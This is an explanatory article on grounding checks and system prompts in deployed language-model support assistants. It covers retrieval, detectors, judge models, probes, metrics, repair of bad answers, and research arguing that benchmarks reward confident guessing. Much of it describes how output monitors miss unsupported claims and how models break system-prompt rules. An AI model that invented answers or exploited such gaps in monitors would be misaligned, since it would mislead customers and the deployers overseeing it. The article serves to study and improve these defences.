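# How hallucinations and ignored instructions get past grounding checks and system prompts

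## What grounding checks and system prompts do in a deployed application

A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, following statistical patterns learned from an enormous amount of writing. Companies that build these models into products such as support chats, search tools and booking assistants are called *deployers*. Many deployers rent the model from a firm like OpenAI or Anthropic and cannot change how it works inside, so they can only choose its input and filter its output.

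Deployers usually rely on two controls. The first is a *grounding check*, an automatic test of whether the model's answer rests on documents the deployer supplied. It targets *hallucinations*, which are fluent, confident statements that are false or that the documents do not support. The second is a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation and should take priority over what the user types. It covers most of the deployer's other concerns, such as tone and refunds.

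### One request, start to finish

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a support assistant. A customer writes that her mattress arrived five weeks ago, that she has slept on it, and that she wants to send it back. (The shop is invented, but real support systems work through the same steps.)

The software first fetches documents relevant to the question and places them in the model's input, so that the model answers from them. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes how the review site's support chatbot does it. The program turns the question into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with lists made from the titles, summaries and headings of about 370 help articles, and picks at most five articles. If a customer has spread the problem over several messages, the software may need to condense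 the conversation first. In *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a bot they built with this extra step for couriers at the delivery company DoorDash. In the mattress example, the software retrieves the shop's returns page, which sets a limit of 30 days from delivery.

Next the software assembles a single input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains rules such as "answer only from the documents below", "if they do not contain the answer, say so" and "never promise a refund". The returns page and the conversation follow. The model then generates a draft. Suppose it writes that the customer missed the 30-day limit by a few days, but that the shop normally allows a week's grace. The limit comes from the returns page, but the week's grace appears nowhere in the input. The model has probably reproduced a pattern common in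 other shops' policies.

Before the customer sees the draft, it goes to the grounding check. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that a production system has to judge every response this way, quickly enough that the check fits inside the request. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a ready-made version. According to its *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check takes the source, the query and the response, and returns two scores, one for grounding in the source and one for relevance to the query. The deployer sets a threshold for each, from 0 to 0.99. With both at 0.7, the software blocks any response that scores lower on either and shows a message that the deployer wrote in advance. If the mattress draft scores 0.55 for grounding, the customer gets that message, but if it scores 0.75, she sees the draft, including its false claim about a week's grace.

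After blocking a draft, DoorDash's system can generate another and check that one. Each retry adds delay, so Jia and colleagues recommend passing the few problem cases to human agents.

### False, unsupported, or both

Under the definition above, a true answer is still a hallucination if the source doesn't support it. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* gives an example in which a model, asked what Amazon was doing in quantum computing, described Amazon Braket, a real Amazon service. The source document contained nothing on the subject, so the grounding check gave the answer a score of 0.01, below the threshold of 0.85, and blocked it.

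An answer can also be supported by its source and still be false. If the furniture shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the page, an assistant that gives the limit as 30 days is wrong. A grounding check will still pass the answer with a high score, because it matches the page.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two criteria for judging an answer's individual claims against a reference text. Under *faithfulness*, the answer is a hallucination if the reference text fails to support any one of its claims. Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination if a claim contradicts the reference text, or if a specific, checkable claim (a date, a name, a number) is untrue. A true detail missing from the reference text therefore counts as a hallucination under faithfulness but not under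 factual correctness. The choice of criterion changes measured results. When Valjakka and colleagues switched their judge models (language models prompted to assess another model's output) from faithfulness to factual correctness, most came closer to human labels of factual correctness.

Researchers also distinguish hallucinations that contradict the source from those that add to it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates both with *Pride and Prejudice*. Naming Charles Dickens as the author contradicts the source, so it is an *intrinsic* hallucination. If an answer correctly names Jane Austen but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, the addition is an *extrinsic* hallucination because the source doesn't give that date, though it may well be true.

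For a support assistant, the deployer usually wants the first criterion, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that it is often the intended target in RAG, but it can be too strict. The default tier of Amazon's check lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. The returns page does not state that this customer's limit has passed. The model had to infer that from "30 days" and "five weeks", so a strict check may mark down the correct half of the draft along with the invented half. AWS offers a second tier that allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing, and advises customers who switch to test their thresholds again.

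### What a system prompt is

Software joins the system prompt, the documents and the customer's messages into one sequence of text, with special markers to show where each part begins and which role it belongs to. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes this procedure for openly available models. The model then continues the sequence. Training has made it more likely to follow rules in the system prompt, such as the rule against promising refunds, but it can still produce text that breaks them. The system prompt does not block such text the way an operating system blocks access to a file after checking the user's account against a list of permissions.

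The ranking of instructions also comes from training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, sets out an *instruction hierarchy* in which root rules come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and guidelines. Quoted text and the output of software tools have no authority of their own. Only OpenAI issues "system" messages in this hierarchy, so the furniture shop's system prompt counts as a developer message. It should still prevail when a customer asks for something it rules out.

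That is the intention, but OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons, including that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use, and that a model may produce the right output in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested how models of early 2025 handled pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to reply only in English and only in French. It concluded that separating system and user prompts "fails to provide a reliable instruction hierarchy".

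*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service assistants, shows the difference between a rule in text and a rule in code. It gives models a written policy and a set of software functions for looking up and changing orders or bookings. If the model tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the function returns an error. In the airline tasks, the baggage allowances exist only in the written policy, so the model has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for and enter the number itself.

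### Four ways through

The two controls depend on each other, because "answer only from these documents" is itself a line in a prompt. A model that follows instructions poorly will therefore also produce ungrounded answers. Yelp's developers use such a line, and Anthropic recommends one in its developer guide, *Reduce hallucinations*. Anthropic also suggests explicitly allowing the model to say that it does not know. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic warned that its techniques reduce hallucinations but "don't eliminate them entirely".

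*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that replayed 100 support interactions through several designs. With three simpler retrieval set-ups, between 4.8% and 6.2% of responses contained a claim that the retrieved articles did not support. With the company's full system, the figure fell below 0.1%. Wang and colleagues credit explicit constraints that favour retrieved content over what the model absorbed in training. The improvement is believable, but the exact figure is harder to trust because a judge model counted the unsupported responses, and its verdicts matched human labels only 87% of the time in a separate test.

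A bad answer can get through at retrieval, at generation, at the check or at the rule.

Retrieval fails when the right page never reaches the model. Yelp reports a "recall@5" of about 94%, which normally means that the right article was among the five retrieved for about 94 test questions in 100. For the other six, even a model that follows its instructions perfectly can only decline or work from the wrong page. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a case in which a government agency's support assistant found the right past ticket and ranked it first or second. A later step that boosted certain kinds of document then moved eight passages from manuals above the ticket, and the answer never mentioned it. Sometimes no right page exists. The operators of the customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) log questions that no evidence covers, so that staff can repair the search or write the missing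 entry.

Generation fails when the model has the page but departs from it, as with the week's grace. Jia and colleagues traced many of DoorDash's errors to outdated or wrong information about the company in the model's training text, some of it from forums such as Reddit and Quora. Yelp's model frequently invented web links. Software can catch these by comparing every link in a draft with the links in the retrieved articles, but comparing the meaning of the draft with that of the articles is much harder.

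The check itself fails when the *detector*, the model or program that carries it out, gives a bad answer a passing score. DoorDash first runs a test that takes little compute, which measures how closely the draft resembles passages of the help articles. Only drafts that fail this test go to a language model for closer inspection. A draft that copied an article almost word for word but changed "30 days" to "40 days" might pass the first test and be sent without that inspection. Jia and colleagues report that their guardrail cut hallucinations by 90%, but they do not give the starting rate.

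The model may break an instruction in the system prompt, and a grounding check may not catch it. Suppose the returns page says that managers may waive the collection fee, but the system prompt forbids the assistant to offer this. The documents fully support a draft that offers the waiver. Amazon's grounding check does not take the system prompt as an input, so it cannot detect the violation. DoorDash's second-stage evaluator checks for compliance with company policy, but only in drafts that the similarity test has flagged. For cancellations and disputes over reviews, where a mistake could have serious consequences, Yelp shows a prewritten response instead of a generated one.

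### Four measures

Take 1,000 draft answers, of which 50 are bad, and a detector that produces these results:

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |

*Recall* is the share of bad answers that the detector flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. (Yelp's "recall@5" uses the same word for finding articles.) The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are bad, 40 of 135, or about 30%. Although the detector's recall and false-alarm rate sound respectable, it blocks more than two good answers for every bad one because good answers are so much more common. If 200 of the 1,000 answers were bad, the same detector's precision would rise to 67%. Raising the threshold generally improves recall but increases false alarms.

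These three measures describe a single pass over a set of answers. A deployer also needs to know whether the assistant handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* to measure this. It is the chance that a system completes a task correctly in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all four of four attempts succeed is about 66% (0.9⁴), and for eight attempts it is about 43%.

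That arithmetic assumes that every task is equally hard. A system that completes the same nine tasks in ten on every attempt also averages 90%, but its pass^4 is 90% too. Real systems fall between these two cases. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 was about 25%, but it would have been about 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard, so the failures must have clustered in particular tasks. *J-tau* (2026) notes that some of τ-bench's tasks are still unsolvable or have no single right outcome.

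People who work on these failures disagree about how to fix them. Some want deployers to check every answer against its sources before releasing it and to invest in better detectors. Others would train the model to abstain when the documents lack the answer and to rank instructions reliably. A third group would move the rules that matter into ordinary software. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the security non-profit OWASP, similarly advises enforcing critical controls independently of the model. A fourth group holds deployers mainly responsible for what the assistant tells customers, because they chose to deploy it.

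## The case for checking every answer against its sources

Researchers who build detectors and companies that sell grounding checks expect language models to keep making mistakes. They want a second system to check every answer before the customer sees it, and they argue that checking an answer is easier than writing one. To answer the question about the mattress, a model has to apply the right rule to the customer's dates and write a reply, and at any word it can mistakenly follow a pattern from its training text. A detector gets the finished reply and the returns page, and only has to decide whether the page supports the reply.

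*MiniCheck* (2024) offers some evidence for this. It describes a detector with 770 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A model of that size could not have written answers as good as those of GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, but the detector matched GPT-4 at judging whether documents support a statement, at a four-hundredth of the cost.

Such a detector reads only text, so a deployer can keep it after switching language models. Its mistakes may also differ from those of the model it checks. Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, warns in *HHEM 2.1* of an "echo chamber" effect when one language model judges the output of a similar one. Vectara has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a specialised classifier as the alternative.

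The case for checking every answer depends on how much the detector's mistakes differ from the first model's. Recall on a test set helps a deployer only if the detector catches errors in the deployer's own system as often. An invented one-week grace period sounds like ordinary shop policy, so a detector that learned from similar text may give it a good score for the same reason that the first model wrote it.

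### One score for the whole answer

The simplest detectors test for *entailment*. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. Developers train an entailment model on pairs of texts that people have labelled. The model then takes the source and the answer together and returns an entailment score between 0 and 1.

Counting the words an answer shares with its source is not enough to check it. In one of AWS's examples, a bank's list of fees gives 23.99% as the charge for paying a credit card bill late, and the answer gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge. Almost every word of the answer appears in the list, but the list does not support the answer.

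Labelled examples of such near misses are scarce, so *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to generate them. GPT-4 wrote documents in which a fact followed only from two sentences together, then wrote new versions without one of those sentences. The detector trained on both versions with opposite labels, so it could not succeed by matching familiar words.

Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives the whole answer one score. Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation* explains that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the answer contains no hallucination, and suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold. Taken literally, that threshold allows answers with a 50% chance of containing an error, even a minor one. Scores can also be badly wrong. In Vectara's example, a summary of the film *Boyhood* named a director and two writers whom the source never mentioned. An early version of HHEM scored the summary 0.98, and version 2.1 scored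 it 0.26.

### Splitting the answer into claims

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) notes that unsupported answers typically mix supported and unsupported claims. A single score for the whole answer does not show which claims are unsupported, so many detectors split the answer into claims and judge each one separately.

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant drafts a longer reply: "You can return a used mattress within 30 days of delivery. You have missed the limit by a few days, but we normally allow a week's grace. We will refund the card you paid with within 14 days of collecting the mattress." This time the software has supplied the returns page and the customer's order record, which gives the delivery date. A language model splits the draft into five claims, and a detector compares each one with the documents.

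| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop accepts used mattresses within 30 days of delivery | Supported | Returns page |
| 2. The customer missed that limit by a few days | Supported | Returns page and order record together |
| 3. The shop normally allows a week's grace | Unsupported | None |
| 4. The refund goes to the card the customer paid with | Supported | Returns page |
| 5. The refund arrives within 14 days of collection | Supported | Returns page |

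Each claim has to make sense without the others, so the model that does the splitting must replace words like "the limit" or "it" with what they refer to. It must also keep small words that change the meaning, such as "not" and "normally", as *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) specifies. Models do this well. When two of the researchers behind *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims by hand, they found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that a reader could not understand alone.

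The verdicts cause more problems. *MiniCheck* compares a claim with each document separately and accepts it if any single document supports it. Claim 2 is correct but fails this test, because the returns page doesn't give the delivery date and the order record doesn't give the limit. Joining the documents before the comparison solves this, and Amazon's check does so by default.

How much text counts as one claim also matters. *MiniCheck* found that judging whole sentences, without splitting them further, still matched GPT-4. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* says that Google's commercial check also treats each sentence as one claim, and fails the whole sentence if any part lacks support. By that rule, the mattress reply contains three claims, and the second fails.

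### One bad claim among several

A detector that judges claims separately must still combine the verdicts into a decision about the whole answer. *Ragas* (2023) divides the number of supported statements by the total. The mattress reply scores 4/5, or 0.8, so it passes a threshold of 0.7, and the customer reads about a week's grace that does not exist. The four supported claims cannot offset that error, because she will act on the invented one.

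Under this method, an error can pass more easily in a longer answer. One bad claim in three gives 0.67 and fails, but one in four gives 0.75 and passes. If the software counted sentences, as Google's does, the mattress reply would score about 0.67 and fail. So the same draft can pass or fail depending on where the software divides it.

Google Cloud describes its score as a loose approximation of the fraction of claims that the sources support. In its own example, an answer that correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic* but says the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet scores 0.54. That is just above the 0.5 threshold that Vectara recommends for its own detector, but the two scores measure different things. A 0.8 from Vectara means a one-in-five chance that something in the answer is wrong, while a 0.8 from Google suggests that about a fifth of the answer has no support.

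The alternative is to judge an answer by its worst claim. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this rule. The method picks out the names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer, looks for each in the retrieved text, and gives the answer the risk score of its riskiest item. Such a rule would block the mattress reply no matter how many correct sentences surrounded the claim about a week's grace.

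The strict rule would also block more good answers. If a detector wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, the rule would reject 23% of entirely correct answers with five claims and 40% of those with ten. A deployer can compromise, for example by applying the rule only to claims about money and deadlines. Google's service returns a score for each claim on request, which is enough to build such a compromise.

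### Marking the unsupported words

Language models process text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes a detector that reads the documents, the question and the answer in one pass and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. The software then joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into a marked passage. In the mattress reply, it should mark "we normally allow a week's grace".

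Kovács and Recski trained their detector, LettuceDetect, on RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model answers in which people marked every unsupported passage. Most recent work on detectors relies on RAGTruth. The answers come from six 2023 models, which answered questions, summarised news and turned business records into prose. Researchers often report results as F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. The larger version of LettuceDetect reached an F1 of 79% at deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to make the same judgment, reached 63%, and fewer than half of the answers it flagged contained a hallucination.

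Training a detector on one kind of text does not prepare it for another. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) reports that the detector LettuceDetect scored 59% at locating unsupported passages in RAGTruth, but only 17% in answers from coding assistants. A new detector trained on code and tool output scored 60% on the same coding answers. Detectors may have a similar problem with support assistants that read order records and booking systems, because those sources look little like news articles.

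In December 2025 vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, introduced a detector called HaluGate that combines a token tagger with an entailment model. Its developers use the example of an assistant that looks up the Eiffel Tower, receives the correct dates and height, and tells the user that builders finished it in 1950 and that it stands 500 metres tall. HaluGate treats the lookup result as the source and works in three steps:

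1. A small classifier decides whether the user's request calls for facts at all. A request for a poem skips the rest.
2. A tagger modelled on LettuceDetect marks the unsupported tokens, here "1950" and "500 meters".
3. An entailment model compares each marked passage with the source. If the source contradicts the passage, HaluGate treats it as a serious error, and if the source is silent, as unverifiable. If the source supports the passage after all, HaluGate drops the flag.

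The tagger's F1 is only 59%, and vLLM says it misses nearly half of all hallucinations. The entailment model removes false alarms but can't recover anything the tagger missed, because it checks only the passages the tagger marked. The announcement nonetheless ends with the promise that "HaluGate will catch it before your users do".

### Asking another language model

A judge model needs no special training. The developer writes a prompt that contains the sources, the answer and a request for a verdict, and the software reads the verdict from the judge's reply. The main attraction is flexibility, since the developer can also ask for reasons and a list of the faulty statements.

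OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a ready-made judge that searches the deployer's files for evidence before deciding whether a statement is supported. OpenAI tested it on 300 statements about the finances of Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, half of them unsupported. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the judge caught 80% of the unsupported statements with a precision of 81%. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the precision was high partly because half the statements were unsupported. If only 5% had been unsupported, as in the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the precision would have been about 18%.

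A stronger model did not always judge better. At 90% recall, GPT-5 had a precision of 69%, while the smaller GPT-5 mini had 81%. GPT-4.1 mini's precision at 80% recall also fell from 85% with 1 megabyte of files to 72% with 105 megabytes, which OpenAI attributes to irrelevant documents in the larger collection. A check that searches for its own evidence can therefore fail at retrieval, just as the assistant can.

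Judges also give different verdicts on the same material. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), rerunning the same requests with GPT-5.4 changed between 10% and 14% of the verdicts on individual claims, though the overall rates moved by at most four points. Averaging over a large test hides most of this variation, but it still affects a deployer who blocks answers one at a time. Vectara found that the precision and recall of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges had nearly swapped compared with published results, and suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in between.

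### Reading a model's internal state

As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, which the next layer uses. Researchers have found that a simple classifier, called a *probe*, can often detect from hidden states whether a statement is supported. Earlier probes read the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so a deployer who rents a model without access to its hidden states could not use these probes.

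*Grounding Probes*, published in October 2026 by Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, removes that obstacle by using the hidden states of a different model. This openly available model, the *observer*, reads the documents, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. The software averages the hidden states for the answer's tokens, taken from a layer near the middle, into one list of numbers. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported. Rathmayr and colleagues learned the weights from 15,090 human-labeled RAGTruth answers.

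They measured success mainly by *AUROC*. Pick one bad answer and one good answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives the bad one the higher risk score, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. These are the results on 2,700 test answers:

| Detector | AUROC | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observers asked directly for a verdict | 0.418–0.728 | 41 ms (smallest observer) |
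| *MiniCheck* | 0.663 | 131 ms (on an older graphics card) |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 0.864 | 81 ms |
| Probe, smallest to largest observer | 0.879–0.894 | 60–198 ms |
| Largest probe averaged with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | at least 198 ms |

The first and fourth rows use the same observer models. When asked in words whether the answer contained anything unsupported, these models did much worse than the probe that read their hidden states. The comparison used a single untuned prompt and models of modest size, so it does not show that judge models in general are poor. The gain in the last row is more useful to a deployer because averaging two detectors helps only if they make partly different mistakes, which is the assumption behind adding a second system.

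The headline figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. GPT-4 wrote unsupported content in 9% of its test answers, and the small model Mistral 7B did so in 56%. A detector can therefore raise its AUROC by giving higher scores to everything the weaker models wrote. When Rathmayr and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each model and averaged the results, the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.896.

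AUROC also doesn't show where to set the threshold. For the two models with error rates near 10%, the largest probe had an F1 of only about 0.40 at the default threshold of 0.5. A deployer whose assistant is usually right would therefore have to use its own labelled answers to set a new threshold.

### Thresholds, speed and length limits

Most services let the deployer set the threshold. Raising it blocks more answers in Amazon's check but fewer in OpenAI's, where the threshold is how confident the judge must be that something is wrong. OpenAI advises starting at 0.7 and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler errors. Amazon also gives 0.7 as the starting point for its second tier.

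A deployer can set HaluGate to block a flagged answer, insert a warning into it, attach a note that only other software sees, or just record the result. They might only record results for a few weeks to learn how many good answers a given threshold would have blocked.

Token taggers and entailment models usually add a fraction of a second. vLLM reports that HaluGate typically adds 76 milliseconds, and at most 162 for 99% of requests. The tagging step takes longer when the deployer supplies more text, rising from about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of documents to 365 for 16,000. Google advertises less than half a second for its service. Vectara claims 0.6 seconds for HHEM on a consumer graphics card, compared with up to 35 seconds for the *Ragas* method with GPT-4.

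Judge models can be too slow for a live chat. OpenAI's default judge took a median of 7 seconds, and more than 43 seconds for one request in 20. With GPT-5, the median was 34 seconds. Leaving out the written explanation shortens the wait by about 40% on average, but a customer would still notice it. Many assistants also display an answer as the model writes it, so a check can come too late. AWS warns that in such cases its relevance check may mark an answer as irrelevant only after the user has seen all of it.

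The cloud services also limit how much text they accept. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives the figures for that company's check.

| Service | Source documents | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100,000 characters | 5,000 characters |
| Google | 200 passages of 10,000 characters each | 4,096 words and full stops |
| Microsoft | 55,000 characters | 7,500 characters |

A page about returns fits easily within these limits, but a long contract may not. Smaller restrictions can matter more in practice. Microsoft's check works only in English and needs a query of at least three words, so "refund mattress" is too short. A deployer who chooses Amazon's second tier must specify it again when updating the settings through Amazon's API, or the service reverts to the default tier, which does not support conversational uses.

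Some grounding checks fail silently. In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* (2025), a customer reported that the check returned a positive result on a text of 750 characters and a negative one at 751, although the documented limit was 7,500. A Microsoft moderator confirmed the bug ten days later. OpenAI's judge has a similar weakness by design. If its reply is garbled, the software records the answer as not flagged. To be safe, a deployer has to watch for the resulting error messages and hold the answer back.

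### Repair after a failed check

Blocking an answer protects the customer from a false statement but leaves the question unanswered. Some systems try to correct the draft instead. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a feature, still in preview, that rewrites unsupported text to match the source. In one example, the draft gives an interest rate of 5%, the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The correction matches the figure to the source but omits the date, the reader's only clue that the rate may be old. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft promises better agreement with the source documents but does not guarantee accuracy.

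Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared several ways to repair hallucinations. Their detector, a specially trained version of Meta's open model Llama 2, flagged 916 of the 2,700 RAGTruth test answers. A program split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims. A second model, the verifier, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The estimate was below 0.5 for 3,014 of them.

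Each answer was then tested under four conditions. In the first, the program left the answer unchanged. In the second, it deleted every claim that scored below 0.5. In the third, it tried to replace each of those claims with the closest passage from the source, and deleted the claim if the replacement failed a further check. In the fourth, a language model rewrote each of those claims. If the rewrite failed, the program tried replacing the claim, and deleted it if that failed too.

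One claim in a news summary said that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed both details, while replacing it with a source sentence or rewriting it kept the prison term and dropped the date. Replacement worked less well on a restaurant review, where it swapped a claim about the ambiance for a source sentence that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence was fully supported but unrelated to the ambiance.

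Three judge models then assessed every version. The table gives the share of answers in which each judge found a hallucination.

| Condition | Claims kept | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the conditions in the same order. Deletion removed the most hallucinations and the most text, and rewriting removed the least of both. This ranking does not show that deletion is the best repair, because deleting every sentence would get a perfect score. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether readers found the repaired answers useful.

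The percentages themselves deserve little trust. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.07 to 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human annotators marked 176 of the 916 answers as free of hallucinations, but before any repair the Qwen judge accepted only 26% of those, and Gemma accepted 2%. The Qwen judge was the same model as the verifier, so the larger improvements it measured may partly reflect the model agreeing with itself.

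The verifier also tended to reject good material. It flagged 2,584 claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human annotations, and the annotators had found no fault with 1,549 of them. As a result, the pipeline edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators considered clean. The annotators may have missed some errors, but probably not in most of those answers.

Repair is also limited to the answers that the first detector flags. Human annotators found hallucinations in 943 of the test set's answers, and the detector missed 203 of them. Those answers never went to the verifier, and in a real product customers would have received them unchanged.

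## The case for training models to abstain and to rank instructions

The detector in that last experiment missed 203 bad answers. Some researchers want to train models not to write such answers, and a group at OpenAI has argued for this most fully. The group attributes both hallucinations and ignored instructions to training. On this view, a model invents a one-week grace period because its training rewarded confident guesses, and it promises a forbidden refund because its training did too little to establish whose instructions come first. Better training would then help every product built on the model, without a second program to inspect each answer.

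Developers train a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *post-training*, developers make the model more useful, often by *reinforcement learning*. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's argument about hallucination covers both stages.

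### Guesses learned from text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" in the factual sense, to mean a plausible falsehood. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation rests on a link between writing statements and sorting them. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them valid and half false. A language model can sort the pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement: anything above a certain threshold counts as valid, and the rest as false. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would have to give them low probabilities, so it would also sort well. It follows that a model that sorts badly must write falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved that

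error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

A question about a birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005. If a model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is close to zero, it will state a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time.

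The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about her. For facts like birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training text. That share helps estimate how many facts never appeared, just as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species can infer that there are more to find. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

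The proof assumes error-free training text, which can include plenty of "I don't know", so cleaner data would not solve the problem. The training text also doesn't contain arbitrary facts such as whether one particular furniture shop allows a week's grace.

All this applies to a model straight after pretraining. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues use this example to reject the claim, which others have tried to prove, that every language model must hallucinate.

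### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the hallucinations that survive post-training. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their scores on public benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A model therefore raises its expected score by guessing, even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

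OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

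Supplying documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to find the needed information, so a model shaped by such tests may well make up an answer when the returns page doesn't contain one.

### A penalty stated in the question

Kalai and colleagues doubt that another specialised hallucination test would help, since the established benchmarks would outweigh it. They would change the scoring of the established ones. Each question would come with a stated *confidence target*, t. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

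Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, meaning it gets 60% of such questions right. With a target of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. Answering then has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. If only accuracy counted, the same guess would have an expected score of +0.6, and the model should answer.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
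|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

If a model has probability q of being right, answering earns it (q − t)/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when q is greater than t.

Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. What is new is telling the model the penalty. No single model can do best on every test if the penalty is hidden, because each penalty calls for a different degree of caution. Once told the penalty, the same model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back on a question about the load limit of a lift. A deployer could also state the penalty in the system message, which would set it once for a whole product.

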